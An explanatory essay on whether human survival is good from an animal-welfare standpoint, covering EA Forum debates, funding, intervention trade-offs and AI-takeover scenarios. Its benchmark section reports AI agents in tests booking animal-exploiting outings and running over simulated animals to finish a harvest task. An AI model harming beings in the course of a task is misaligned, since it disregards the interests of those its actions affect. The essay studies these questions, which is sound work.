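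Voters' estimates of the risk differed widely. Greg Colbourn put the chance of extinction within five years at more than 50% unless people do more to prevent it. Another voter put the chance of "doom" within 20 years at 0.5%.

The written comments show what people thought of the premise more clearly than the votes do. More than a dozen people favoured work on extinction because they doubted that anyone can reliably improve the far future. Nick Laing thought the effects of such attempts would fade to almost nothing within 20 years, and asked for an example of a future-focused project from 20 years ago that still mattered. At least as many commenters expected the future to be bad, couldn't tell whether it would be good, or thought that preventing suffering should come first. Several of them mentioned farmed animals. Tom Gardiner wrote that, from a battery hen's point of view, it would have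 been much better if her distant ancestors had lost their ecological niche before humans could domesticate them.

So doubt about the premise was one of the two most common reasons people gave, and the other had little to do with it.

The definition of "we" also divided voters who were worried about AI. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought AI risk deserved the most attention, but he voted against the motion because most AI catastrophes would leave some intelligent life in existence. One reader thought he had used the slider the wrong way round. William Kiely ignored the definition because it would count a takeover that killed every human as survival, and he voted fairly strongly in favour.

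Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a world run by AIs without consciousness or moral value would count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt objected that this would build a moral judgement into the question. People who disagreed about which AIs have moral value would then disagree about what they were voting on.

### The debate of March 2026

The second debate ran on the EA Forum from 23 to 29 March 2026, with the motion "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". The topic had come third in a vote among Forum users. In *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*, Tremlett (2026) invited people to improve the original version, which covered all other sentient beings and so might have included digital minds.

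An intermediate version said that AGI would "probably" go well for animals, and *Announcing* defined that as a 70% chance. A commenter pointed out that this made little sense on a sliding scale, because a voter either thinks the chance is at least 70% or doesn't. Tremlett dropped the word, but some voters kept using the definition. Michael Dickens, who put the chance at about 70%, wondered whether that placed him in the exact middle of the scale.

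Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals*, posted a picture of the final vote. Steven Rouk, who had leaned towards disagreement, saw a slight majority on that side and a lot of uncertainty overall. He noticed one cluster of voters who mostly disagreed, another who slightly agreed, and a large gap where people who mostly agreed would have been.

The motion is only about how animals would fare if the future went well for humans, so that result doesn't show whether voters accept the positive-future premise either. A voter could expect animals to do badly and still think human survival is good, because there might be many happy humans or digital minds.

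Voters also read the motion in different ways. Peter Wildeford placed himself near the middle because he saw two questions in it. He doubted that the things that make AGI go well for humans would also make it go well for animals, because developers might train AI to imitate present-day values, and animals' fate would then depend on how human morals changed. But he thought that if things did go well for humans, for whatever reason, rapid growth and new technology would probably move society away from factory farming. Another voter, VRehnberg, asked whether animals would be better off than if they were extinct, and thought they probably would.

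Even people with similar values disagreed. Alistair Stewart and a voter called SimonM_ both prioritize preventing suffering. SimonM_ put his disagreement at 90% to 95%, partly because a thriving humanity might spread wild animals to other planets. Stewart expected animals to do well, but he would say AGI had gone well for humans only if they kept and developed their moral wisdom, which he thought would lead them to stop exploiting animals. He considered that future very unlikely. The two may have expected similar futures but disagreed about which ones would count as going well.

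Voters in both debates were self-selected, and the slider didn't record what they worked on. In 2026 it also had no labels at first, so one user couldn't tell which end meant agreement. Another voter moved slightly towards agreement to avoid being a pessimist. The votes are decent evidence that opinion on the Forum is divided, but very weak evidence of how AI-safety researchers or animal advocates in general would answer.

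### Where people stand

A person's field only loosely predicts their position. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* claims that, for people who care about the far future, the AI-safety community already is the animal-welfare community. Its writer could not think of any long-standing member who would refuse to seriously consider whether animals are conscious, and thought the community had more developed ideas than animal advocates about what superintelligence would mean for animals.

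One commenter, by contrast, hardly ever saw people in AI safety publicly discuss what alignment means for animals, and often saw them dismiss the subject by saying that some humans care about animals, so an aligned AI will too. The commenter thought this was probably true, but far too quick an argument for something so important. Both accounts could be accurate, since people can think carefully about a question but seldom write about it. Both rest only on personal experience.

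Many animal advocates who follow AI also think the two fields belong together. In the post *the state of the aixanimals field*, a fundraiser for animal charities describes the future of animal welfare as in many ways a subset of the problems that AI-safety researchers already work on. Aidan Kankyoku wants both causes to join a wider movement to "Make AI Go Well", according to *Best of*, a selection from the 18 essays written for the 2026 debate. But Kankyoku and the fundraiser both want some people to work specifically on animals, because they don't trust general alignment research to protect animals.

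Other people think that efforts to save humanity may do harm. John Salter rejected work to prevent human extinction because he expected the far future to be bad on average. When someone asked why he didn't try to make extinction more likely, he answered that it would be hard to do without lying or killing people. Matthew Dahlhausen thought an AI that followed the combined wishes of today's humans would do more harm than good. He listed changes that would make him favour work to prevent extinction more: the end of factory farming, serious efforts to help wild animals, meeting the world's development goals nearly on time, and much less inequality.

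Views within this group vary. Jo_ thinks a human-friendly AI would be worse for animals in expectation than a rogue one, but doesn't conclude that AI-safety work is bad overall.

Some people think nobody can answer either question. In 2025 David Mathers wrote only that he had no idea, and DiGiovanni called this the most honest answer for anyone who cares about everybody equally. Buhler explained that he meant his 2026 vote of 0% agreement to express the agnosticism he had defended in his essay, although the vote looks like extreme pessimism.

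Finally, many animal advocates continue their present campaigns. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, thinks this is the default even among those who have heard about AI risk. (Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to change the world's economy, politics and society drastically.) He thinks it is clearly a mistake for most advocates who expect such AI soon, but may make sense for those who have weighed the evidence and don't expect it. He has more sympathy for advocates who decide that nobody can foresee or influence what AI will do, and so choose campaigns that will help animals within a few years. Neither group needs an opinion about whether human survival is good.

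### Organisations and money

AI safety has received far more money than work on AI and animals. *the state of the aixanimals field* says that billions of dollars have gone into AI safety. The main funders of work on AI and animals had pooled $300,000 for new projects, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had announced between $2 million and $4 million for animal welfare, though it might not pay it out until the following year.

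Animal advocacy as a whole is also small. In the 2025 debate, Kenneth Diao cited an estimate by Animal Advocacy Careers that campaigns for farmed animals receive less than $200 million a year worldwide. If that is about right, the $300,000 and the whole $4 million round would together be about 2% of a year's funding. According to the fundraising post, animal advocates should ideally have put at least 10% of their money into preparing for rapid progress in AI. The post was written to raise money for a new grant-making body, the Falcon Fund, so its writer had a reason to stress the shortage, but even $4 million would pay for only a small field.

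Sentient Futures, formerly AI for Animals, does the most to bring the two groups together. It runs conferences that employees of leading AI companies attend, and it covers digital minds as well as animals. The fundraiser complains that building a community before there were concrete projects has left people confused about what the field is for.

*the state of the aixanimals field* lists only one organisation that works directly on aligning AI with animals' interests, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning. It tests how AI models respond to questions affecting animals and studies how companies could improve the results. It moved to Mexico because it couldn't otherwise afford the rent, so it is far from the San Francisco companies it hopes to influence.

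Several established groups have taken up the subject alongside their other work. Anima International helped get a line about risks to non-human welfare into the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers. Rethink Priorities has reported on what AI means for farmed fish and other aquatic animals. At New York University, Jeff Sebo's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy is starting a project on the welfare of both animals and AI systems. Two other groups don't clearly belong to either side. The Wild Animal Initiative studies wild animals, which most campaigners and most AI researchers ignore, and the Center for Reducing Suffering is concerned with the suffering of all sentient beings.

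Large funders tend to manage the two causes separately. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, listed farm animal welfare under Global Health and Wellbeing and AI risk under Global Catastrophic Risks. It did publish *What Could AI Mean for Animals?*, but in its newsletter on farm animals. A funder organised this way can easily support both causes without deciding how one affects the other.

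The investor Jaan Tallinn, whom the fundraiser quotes, wants to support moral ideas that might lead powerful AIs to treat humans well if humans lose control. He includes mercy towards other species among these ideas, so even someone who cared only about people could have a reason to fund animal advocacy.

### What the disagreement is about

One EA Forum user made a spreadsheet to help people choose between AI safety and work on AI and animals. Its inputs are how bad it would be if the future went badly for humans or for animals, how likely each outcome is, and how much of the work that helps humans would also help animals. People who agree that human survival is good could still enter very different numbers.

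Their numbers would depend partly on when they expect transformative AI to arrive. Harris thinks it could come by 2030, while many corporate campaigns for farmed animals take three to five years to make a difference. An advocate who shares his forecast has a reason to change plans now that someone expecting another 40 years of ordinary politics lacks. In the 2025 debate, Robi Rahman used timing to argue for work on preventing extinction. He expected dangerous technologies to be most likely to kill everyone soon after their invention, which would leave plenty of time to improve the future if people survived. But he admitted that superintelligence might lock in the world's values during the same short period.

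People also trust different kinds of evidence. At least ten voters in 2026 reasoned from history, in which technology that helped humans has often been terrible for farmed animals. Others reasoned from what advanced technology would make possible. One voter, OscarD, argued that very cheap intelligence would remove most of today's trade-offs, so outcomes would depend on what people ultimately want, and that more people want animals to do well than badly. Erich Grunewald used both kinds of evidence. He agreed that the record was bad, but compared it with the industrial revolution, which he said probably made many people worse off before it made them better off.

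Historical comparisons can also support opposite conclusions about when to act. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* asks readers to imagine leading the American animal protection movement in 1935, after a lifetime of work on beaten horses, stray dogs and vivisection, and hearing that farmers are trying out battery cages. In hindsight, a leader in that position should have dropped nearly everything to stop the cages. Niki Dupuis wrote a similar thought experiment set in 1800, when hardly anyone could have foreseen factory farming and an attempt to prepare for it would probably have gone wrong. A central question is whether, for AI, the 2020s are more like 1935 or 1800, and nobody on either side has a good way to tell.

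Animal advocates have a particular reason to want firm evidence. The fundraiser says that a dollar can keep a hen out of a cage for ten years, so if the money goes to a speculative AI project instead, a hen that could have been spared stays in a cage. But not all AI-safety workers favor speculative projects. In 2025, much of the resistance to work on improving the far future came from people who preferred work on preventing extinction because they thought it was more likely to succeed.

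Moral weights are another source of disagreement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of superintelligent AI, is highly confident that animals' welfare doesn't count morally. According to a commenter on *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, Yudkowsky thinks that only a being with a self can have experiences, and that having a self requires a mind able to represent itself. He suggests that even human babies may lack a self until they are about 18 months old. The commenter remembered him saying he hoped he was right, because the world would otherwise be a kind of hell. If so, he agrees with animal advocates that factory farms would be terrible if hens could suffer, even though he disagrees with them about what animals feel.

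Few people in AI safety share that theory. A more common difference may be the one the post's writer describes: a gut feeling that a future of flourishing humans, with no animal suffering and almost none of today's animals, would be at least 90% as good as one where those animals flourished too. The writer also expects the worst futures to involve the deliberate torture of humans, which would be worse than the incidental suffering of wild animals. Someone who believes this can care a good deal about animals and still spend nearly all their time on risks to people.

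The rest of the divide is partly cultural. Harris says many animal advocates assume that AI is a subject for nerds, science-fiction fans and technology executives. Animal advocates have also usually worked among people who never think about animals, and may expect AI researchers to be the same. Elif Özdemir thought AI researchers were failing to apply their own reasoning to animals. They don't assume that a more intelligent AI will automatically be good for humans, so they shouldn't assume that more powerful humans will automatically be good for animals.

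This suggests that the premise explains a fairly small part of the division. It explains why people like Salter won't support work against extinction, but not why a hen campaigner and an alignment researcher do different jobs. Those two could agree about the future and still disagree about dates, evidence or what a hen feels.

### People who belong to both groups

Some people think the division is overstated. Harris has been a vegan and animal advocate for over a decade and worked full-time on farmed animals for years before moving towards AI safety, the welfare of AI systems and building the effective altruism movement. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* says that many people in the AI-safety community have done significant work for animals.

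Debates like the one in 2025 may make the division look deeper than it is. In *jackva's quick takes*, jackva objected that publicly weighing extinction prevention against improving the future alienates possible allies and has little practical use. jackva argued that most work to prevent existential risk, broadly understood, makes extinction less likely and also improves the futures in which people survive. Wildeford made a similar point about policy work, much of which deals with several kinds of disaster at once.

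These are good reasons to cooperate on a treaty or a safety standard, but they won't satisfy someone who thinks human survival itself does harm. Overlapping membership has also not produced much work on animals. Optimists say many people in AI safety care about animals, yet a fundraiser could find only one small organisation working directly on the problem. These people may expect general alignment research to be enough, or they may care about animals less than they care about other things.

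A third explanation, from Kevin Xia's *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, is that two people with identical forecasts could sensibly focus on different futures. He supposes a 5% chance of catastrophe, a 5% chance of a future that is wonderful for everyone, and a 90% chance of one that is all right for humans. People who want to protect humanity will focus on the catastrophe. If the future that is all right for humans would be bad for animals, people who want to protect animals may do better to focus on that one.

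They would still put the catastrophe first if they thought it more than 18 times as bad (90 divided by 5) and both problems were equally easy to work on. Whether they think so may depend on the premise. Someone who counts the loss of humanity's whole future could easily think a catastrophe is 18 times as bad. But if Buhler is right that a rogue AI would shut the farms, the catastrophe might be better for farmed animals than the future that humans would find all right.

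## Which interventions hold up under which view

A funder who is unsure whether human survival is good still has to choose between projects. Some projects look worthwhile either way, while others would do harm if survival is bad. An example with invented numbers helps to sort them.

In the table, an empty world is worth 0. Each row shows the value of human rule and of AI rule under one outlook, and how much three achievements would add to expected value.

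| Outlook | Human rule | AI rule | One point less pandemic extinction | One point less AI takeover | Human-run futures one unit better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 100 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.8 |
| Parity | 100 | 100 | +1 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Suffering-weighted | −20 | −20 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |
| Animal-focused | −10 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.09 | +0.8 |

Optimists here expect a rogue AI to produce nothing of value. The parity view, which is close to Barnett's, is that it would do as well as humans. People in the animal-focused row think humans would keep farming animals or spread wildlife, while an AI would leave few animals alive.

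As before, each result depends only on the difference between two outcomes. A one-percentage-point cut in pandemic risk is worth 0.01 × (100 − 0) = 1 to the optimist, and the same cut in takeover risk is worth 0.01 × (−10 − (−1)) = −0.09 to the animal-focused person. The last column assumes an 80% chance that humans end up in charge, close to MacAskill's rough figure for surviving the century.

Small changes to the invented numbers can reverse some of these signs. If the animal-focused person thought wild animals would keep suffering after a pandemic, and valued that world at −15 instead of 0, preventing the pandemic would add 0.05. If they expected a rogue AI to fill space with suffering workers, and valued that outcome at −30, preventing a takeover would add 0.2.

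The last column is positive in every row because an improvement is good by definition. But what counts as a unit of improvement depends on the outlook, so a single project may not deliver one in all four rows. For example, an optimist would count creating more happy people as an improvement, but someone who thinks only suffering matters would not.

The table also leaves out what each achievement costs. Suppose the same money could buy either a one-point cut in pandemic risk or a tenth of a unit of improvement. The optimist would get 1 from the cut and only 0.08 from the improvement. If the money could buy two units of improvement, the optimist would get 1.6 and should choose improvement instead. For someone in the suffering-weighted row, only improvement does any good of the three, so they should choose it even if it is expensive, as long as they can tell what an improvement is.

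### Preventing extinction

The table covers only the long-term future and leaves out the people a pandemic would kill. Most pandemics also would not come close to causing extinction. So even someone who accepts the −0.2 has good reasons to support vaccines and disease monitoring.

Optimists have a different objection to answer. Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost-effective?*, accept that nearly all lives lie in the future and that those lives are good. They deny that this makes preventing extinction the best use of money. They imagine a donor who cares about every future life and adds to the spending of governments that care only about people now alive. If governments spend sensibly, their last dollar protects as many present lives whichever threat they spend it on. The donor then only needs to know how lasting each kind of loss would be:

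long-term value ratio = share of present and future lives lost ÷ share of present lives lost

Extinction has a ratio of 1, because everyone is lost on both counts. But a war that killed half of all people and destroyed half of all capital would also have a ratio of 1. Each survivor would have as much capital as before and earn the same wages. On standard economic models, survivors would have as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population would permanently stay at half its expected size.

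Alexandrie and Eden even describe a project that would add more future lives per dollar than preventing extinction, by saving people with bednets and adding enough capital to support them. Saving a life with bednets costs about $5,000, and providing one more person's share of the world's capital costs about $40,000. At $45,000 per life, $100 adds about 0.0022 people to a world of 8 billion, and the proportional increase is permanent. With the 10²⁴ future lives that Greaves and MacAskill expect, that increase amounts to 2.75 × 10¹¹ extra lives, more than 1,000 times their figure for pandemic prevention. Alexandrie and Eden warn against taking this number literally, since one model of family size would have to hold for as long as humanity lasts.

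Donors rarely face such a clear-cut choice, because spending on pandemic preparedness makes pandemics of every size less likely. A donor who holds the suffering-weighted view would consider a permanently larger population a loss.

### Whether anyone can improve the future

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that longtermists shouldn't focus on existential risk alone, because many projects can change the long-term future in other ways. Such a focus would make sense if likely futures fell into two sharply different groups, one of them extremely good. If their value is spread across a range instead, moving from a poor future to a decent one could be worth a great deal.

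Critics doubt that anyone knows how to do this. Manheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that people know the likely causes of extinction and have some idea how to prevent them, but nobody can map how the future would branch if humanity survives. He thinks most attempts to improve these futures would help in some and do harm in others, with unknown probabilities. If he is right, no amount of money could secure the +0.8 in the table.

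Tyler John replied that AI could make the far future easier to steer. If people built extremely powerful agents with stable, well-understood goals, those agents would determine what happened, so choosing their goals would have predictable effects. Manheim answered that John was assuming AI alignment would succeed, and that powerful agents with simple goals would almost guarantee a very bad outcome. Derek Shiller claimed, more modestly, that technology may help future institutions keep to their aims for much longer than past ones, which lost sight of theirs because their members changed and outside events disrupted them.

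John also asked how anyone can value survival for the sake of the far future without assuming something about what the survivors will do. An optimist who can predict that survivors will mostly do good should perhaps also be able to find a way to make them do slightly better. Manheim replied that people can want to prevent extinction without being longtermists. They can, but then they aren't relying on the positive-future premise and don't need to compare the two kinds of work by their effects over millions of years.

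Part of this dispute is about how to label alignment research. Maxime Riché counts it as one of the best ways to improve the quality of the future, while Manheim thinks most people would classify it as preventing extinction. If Riché's label is right, work on quality is largely AI safety work, and so is about as tractable as AI safety.

Work to reduce s-risks avoids some of the difficulty, since people with different ideals can agree that certain outcomes would be terrible. For instance, if 0.1 percentage points of probability among human-run futures shift from a future worth −1,000 to one worth 0, the average value of those futures rises by one unit. The optimist and the pessimist would both value that change at +0.8. Some of the same research, such as making AI systems less likely to carry out threats, might also help if an AI took control. But nobody can observe an averted s-risk, so researchers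 would get almost no feedback on whether their work succeeded.

### Widening the moral circle, and helping animals now

In *What success looks like for animals*, Masterson lists ways AI might help widen the moral circle. AI tools could help animal charities tailor their message to each reader, or help scientists show the public what animals can do and feel. A chatbot could also remind a user who asks for a steakhouse that they earlier claimed to oppose animal cruelty. Masterson admits that companies have commercial reasons not to build such a chatbot.

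There is some evidence that attitudes can change. In a randomised trial from 2024, people trained in compassion-focused therapy still reported more moral concern for every group, including animals, three months later. In a survey of 14,131 adults in 13 EU countries and the UK, about half supported national bans on intensive octopus farming and fewer than one in five opposed them. Messages about what octopuses feel were the most persuasive. But three months is very short compared with the long-term future, and people give up little by banning a kind of farm that hardly exists yet, whereas they would give up much more by banning battery chicken farming.

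Moral-circle work can also backfire. Meat companies can use the same tools of persuasion as charities. The kind of concern that spreads matters as well as the amount. People who come to love wild nature may want to spread it to other planets, and people who come to care about digital minds become easier to blackmail with threats to harm those minds.

The case for present-day animal welfare work doesn't depend on any of the rows. A hen who leaves a cage is better off now, whoever later controls the galaxies, and people who accept bracketing can set aside distant effects that nobody can judge. In the discussion of Manheim's post, Nick Laing argued that most people who deliberately improved the future did so by winning concrete changes in their own time. His examples include the abolition of slavery, votes for women, free HIV treatment and the campaign for cage-free eggs. Such changes can be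 hard to reverse once people benefit from them, but this seems less certain for cage-free reforms, which benefit hens.

Some current campaigns would matter more if AI advances quickly. Plant-based meat costs about twice as much per pound as beef and more than four times as much as chicken, according to Nielsen data cited by Masterson. AI-driven research could lower the price, and automation would remove animal farming's advantage from cheap labour. Neither would help much where the law forbids the substitutes, so it could be useful to repeal bans on cultivated meat before the technology is ready.

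### Training AI to weigh animals' interests

If humans stay in charge but AI systems do much of the work, those systems will make many decisions that affect animals. Advocates and researchers have therefore begun to test how models behave in such cases and to look for ways to change that behavior.

AnimalHarmBench (Arturs Kaņepājs and colleagues, 2025) consists of questions about various kinds of harm to animals, and another language model grades the answers. But a model can answer a question about bullfighting thoughtfully and still book a customer a ticket to a bullfight. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving ten models tools to search for and book outings. The customers never mentioned animal welfare. For each customer, the model could choose from six to eight outings, and the one that best matched the request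 always involved exploiting animals.

An agent that booked at random would have avoided exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time, and the other nine models scored lower, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 last at 19%. But random booking is an odd baseline, because a customer who asks for an authentic Seville spectacle may well want a bullfight, and nobody has tested what human travel agents would book.

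When the researchers told the models that they worked for a company that favoured trips good for "the people, animals, and places" involved, avoidance of harmful activities rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, or 48 on average. So the models can recognise these harms but mostly don't act on them unless told that their employer cares about them. They were also inconsistent, and on average avoided a dolphin swim in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando 1% of the time. They tended to do better where more of the public discussion of an activity concerned animal welfare, which is a bad sign for animals that nobody has campaigned for.

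A second test, *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, a model could drive over it without using extra fuel or go round it, which usually took two units of fuel. The models had fuel to spare. All nine avoided rocks, which damage the tractor, so they understood the choice. When the instructions listed morality among the criteria for judging the crew, GPT-5.6 Terra ran over 0.4% of the animals and GPT-4o mini ran over 98.8%. Five of the six models that the researchers classed as reasoning models killed fewer than 6% under those instructions, but all six killed more than 84% when the line about morality was removed.

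Even with that line, Claude Sonnet 5 killed 18% of the animals instead of 3% once the researchers added four lines about how the tractor works, and Gemini 2.5 Flash killed 39% instead of 4%. Every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, perhaps because farm animals are somebody's property. Of the four models that took both the travel and tractor tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test, so neither score measures general kindness to animals. Models that kill animals in a game also might not kill real ones.

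Training can change these tendencies, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a small open model on about 3,000 artificial documents that presented concern for animals as part of being a competent, helpful AI. It scored 77% on ANIMA, their own test of reasoning about animal welfare. A model they trained on questions and answers with similar content scored 40%. But its training data included only about 1/27 as much text on the subject, so the gap may reflect quantity as much as format.

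The advantage had disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) report a more encouraging result on their organisation's website. After later instruction training, a model trained on documents about animal welfare was still ahead of one trained on documents about urban density, by 55.7% to 44.8%. How long the effect lasts evidently depends on how the models are trained and compared.

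Whether a model keeps its compassion for animals also depends on what it is trained to do later. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), a model that had learned this compassion scored 60.2% on the English questions in ANIMA. Its score fell to 35.7% after training to be generally helpful, but was 65.2% after training to write code instead. (ANIMA was called the Animal Harm Benchmark until May 2026, when it was renamed because another group was using the name.) AI companies can't skip helpfulness training because their products need to be helpful, so they would have to repeat the compassion training afterwards or find a way to preserve its effects.

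Advocates outside the companies might influence training through what they publish. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) found that text asserting a position on animal welfare moved a model towards that position, while text that only described a scene did not. The model was tiny by present standards, so the finding is at best a hint about larger ones. The rest of this research needs outside checks too, because members of one small organisation, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning, helped write the two agent tests and all the studies of ANIMA.

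Companies could also include animals in the published rules for their models, but the effect of such a rule would depend on whether it could be overridden. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) separates root-level rules from defaults that users or developers may override. A meat company could therefore override a default that favoured animals, but not a root-level rule. Anthropic's constitution, which describes Claude's intended character, is written for its general-access models, and the company acknowledges that some specialised models don't fully fit it. A model built to manage livestock might be among them. The EU's voluntary code mentions risks to non-human welfare but doesn't require any particular test.

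### The danger of teaching the wrong values

Animal advocates who gained influence over an AI's values would have to decide what to teach it. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* arranges the options from broad principles such as compassion to specific outcomes such as replacing all farming with cultivated meat. It assigns 98% confidence to the claim that AI should treat animals as sentient, 85% to the claim that AI should work to reduce suffering and increase happiness, and only 55% to a claim about how the capacity for welfare grows with the number of neurons.

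Current training methods can't reliably give a model the different degrees of confidence a person has in their beliefs, so it might treat a 55% guess as firmly as a 98% one. That could matter a great deal, because Brauner and Grosse-Holz's estimate of the future changed from positive to negative when they switched from counting neurons to taking the square root of the count. If an AI learned either rule as fact and could no longer unlearn it, it might act on a mistaken rule for the whole future.

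Anima International therefore favours teaching a few broad values and leaving harder questions to more capable AIs. One way to teach these values is to train models on many practical cases that advocates agree about. For example, a company's purchasing agent should buy higher-welfare eggs if the extra cost is reasonable. Nobody knows whether a model trained on such cases would also make good decisions about questions such as whether to redesign wild species so that predators no longer hunt.

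The smallest useful set of values might be compassion and fairness towards every being that can suffer, whatever it is made of. Advocates for digital minds could support these values too, which would make it easier to persuade AI companies to adopt them. But a broad value can be dangerous on its own. An AI that cared only about reducing suffering would have a reason to eliminate every being that can suffer, as critics say of negative utilitarianism. Animal advocates therefore also have an interest in what other values the AI learns.

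### Comparing animal-specific work, general alignment and a pause

In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Dickens estimated whether a dollar does more good when spent on aligning AI with animals' interests or on alignment in general. He assumed a dollar buys more progress on a problem that is cheaper to solve. In his model, the work for animals helps only if people solve alignment in general (he estimates a 12% chance) and the aligned AI would otherwise have been bad for animals (30%).

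He guessed that the animal-specific problem is between 3 and 30 times cheaper to solve. He also multiplied the value of work on it by between 1 and 10, because early spending in a tiny field attracts other people. If those ranges average about 12 and 4, then:

12 × 4 × 0.12 × 0.30 ≈ 1.7

A dollar therefore makes about 1.7 times as much progress on the animal-specific problem, even after allowing for the chance that the work is wasted. Counting only the benefits to animals, Dickens found a dollar for animal-specific work 2.7 times as good as a dollar for general alignment. His 90% range is 0.34 to 7.9, so the true figure could easily be below 1. If animal-specific work attracts nobody else, general alignment comes out 1.5 times better for animals.

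The inputs are mostly Dickens's intuitions, and he calls the result a close call. He left the benefit to humans out of the comparison, so a donor who also cares about people should lean more towards general alignment. A donor who fears a future full of wild animal suffering should lean away from it. If that future is bad enough that general alignment harms animals in expectation, comparing the two interventions by a ratio no longer makes sense.

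A commenter suggested that researchers should align AI with all sentient beings from the start, since that would include humans. Dickens answered that most alignment research is about how to give an AI any goal without disaster, and would apply equally well to a goal that included animals. Choosing the goal is a separate and mostly political problem. This gives people in the parity and animal-focused rows a reason to support alignment research that the takeover column doesn't include. They can't improve human-run futures through AI unless somebody knows how to give an AI a goal, though the same research would also help others give it a worse one.

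Dickens would rather campaign for a pause on building superintelligent AI until people know how to make it safe. He already thought this was better than funding more alignment research. Since his model didn't put animal-specific work far ahead of alignment research, he inferred that a pause is better than animal-specific work too. That follows only if he thinks a pause is more than two or three times as good as alignment research, because by his figures, animal-specific work is about that much better.

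The value of a pause also depends on the outlook. An optimist loses little by waiting if the wait makes a takeover less likely. On the parity view, a takeover is no loss, while Barnett counts long delays as a harm to people who die waiting for better medicine. In the suffering-weighted row, a pause is worthwhile only if people use it to make the future less cruel. If AI would otherwise have ended animal farming, each year of delay means another year of slaughter, but a pause would also leave more time to improve attitudes to animals before those attitudes become fixed.

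In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, Dickens gives another reason to go slowly. He thinks that if we don't slow down much, the most likely way to solve alignment is to have AI systems do it for us. But he argues that people who rely on that plan have no idea what the solution will look like, so they can't predict whether it will be good for animals.

### Pairing AI safety with work for animals

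A donor who thinks that AI safety helps people but may harm animals could hedge by funding both AI safety and work for animals. The work for animals is meant to make up for any harm from AI safety, so that the combination is good for people and animals.

Buhler doubts that anyone can get the proportions right. Suppose $100 of AI safety work leaves animals between 0 and 6 units worse off, and $100 of animal work leaves them between 1 and 3 units better off. If the AI safety work does no harm, the donor doesn't need to add anything. If it does 6 units of harm, offsetting it takes $200 of animal work when that work goes well and $600 when it goes badly. With real projects, the ranges are far wider and have no clear limits, so the donor can't be sure that even $600 is enough. If the animal work could itself harm animals, no amount is guaranteed to offset the harm.

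He adds that the animal work must not do much harm to humans, or the donor will only have moved the problem. He compares the hedge to speeding up AI while also funding AI safety. Some mix of the two may be good for humanity, but the right proportion is very hard to find.

These are strong objections to anyone who claims that a mixed portfolio is certain to be good for animals. They are weaker against a donor who only wants to reduce the chance of doing serious harm, since the $300 of animal work in the example is a better hedge than none. The donor can also choose animal work that helps most in the futures where humans keep control, which is when the harm Buhler worries about would happen. A cage-free campaign helps hens whether or not AI safety succeeds. Teaching AI to care about animals matters mainly if humans keep control, so it is a better hedge, though more speculative.

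### Why sceptics don't try to hasten extinction

Writers who doubt that survival is good have still argued against trying to cause extinction, even though causing it may seem to be worth +0.2 to someone who values preventing it at −0.2. They have several reasons that don't depend on becoming more optimistic about the future.

People who hold the suffering-weighted outlook might be wrong about what matters. Suppose someone is 80% confident in that outlook and 20% confident in the optimist's. If the two scales are comparable, which is doubtful, human rule is worth 0.8 × (−20) + 0.2 × 100 = +4 to them. Extinction would also be permanent and leave nobody to discover the mistake.

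Other people also get a say, and most want humanity to continue. If a pessimist spent money to make extinction one point more likely and an optimist spent the same amount to make it one point less likely, their efforts would cancel out. If both worked on improving human-run futures instead, each could gain up to 0.8. Pessimists are a small minority and need other people's trust and help to prevent suffering. If anyone thought they were planning a catastrophe, they would lose both and discredit everyone with similar views.

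An attempt to end humanity would probably fail, and failure would be terrible. Suppose it had a 1% chance of succeeding and otherwise left a human-run future half a unit worse, because of the war, fear and repression that followed. In the suffering-weighted row, the expected gain is 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.5. The attempt would do more harm than good in expectation even by the pessimist's standard, before counting the pain of the people it kills or injures.

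All of this depends on facts and probabilities that a pessimist could dispute, but the rights of the people who would die do not. A doctor who thinks a patient's life has become worse than death may not end it against the patient's will, and someone who thinks an empty world would be better may not kill people against their will to bring it about. People have no similar duty to fund extinction prevention ahead of every other cause, so a pessimist such as John Salter can spend his time and money on reducing suffering instead.
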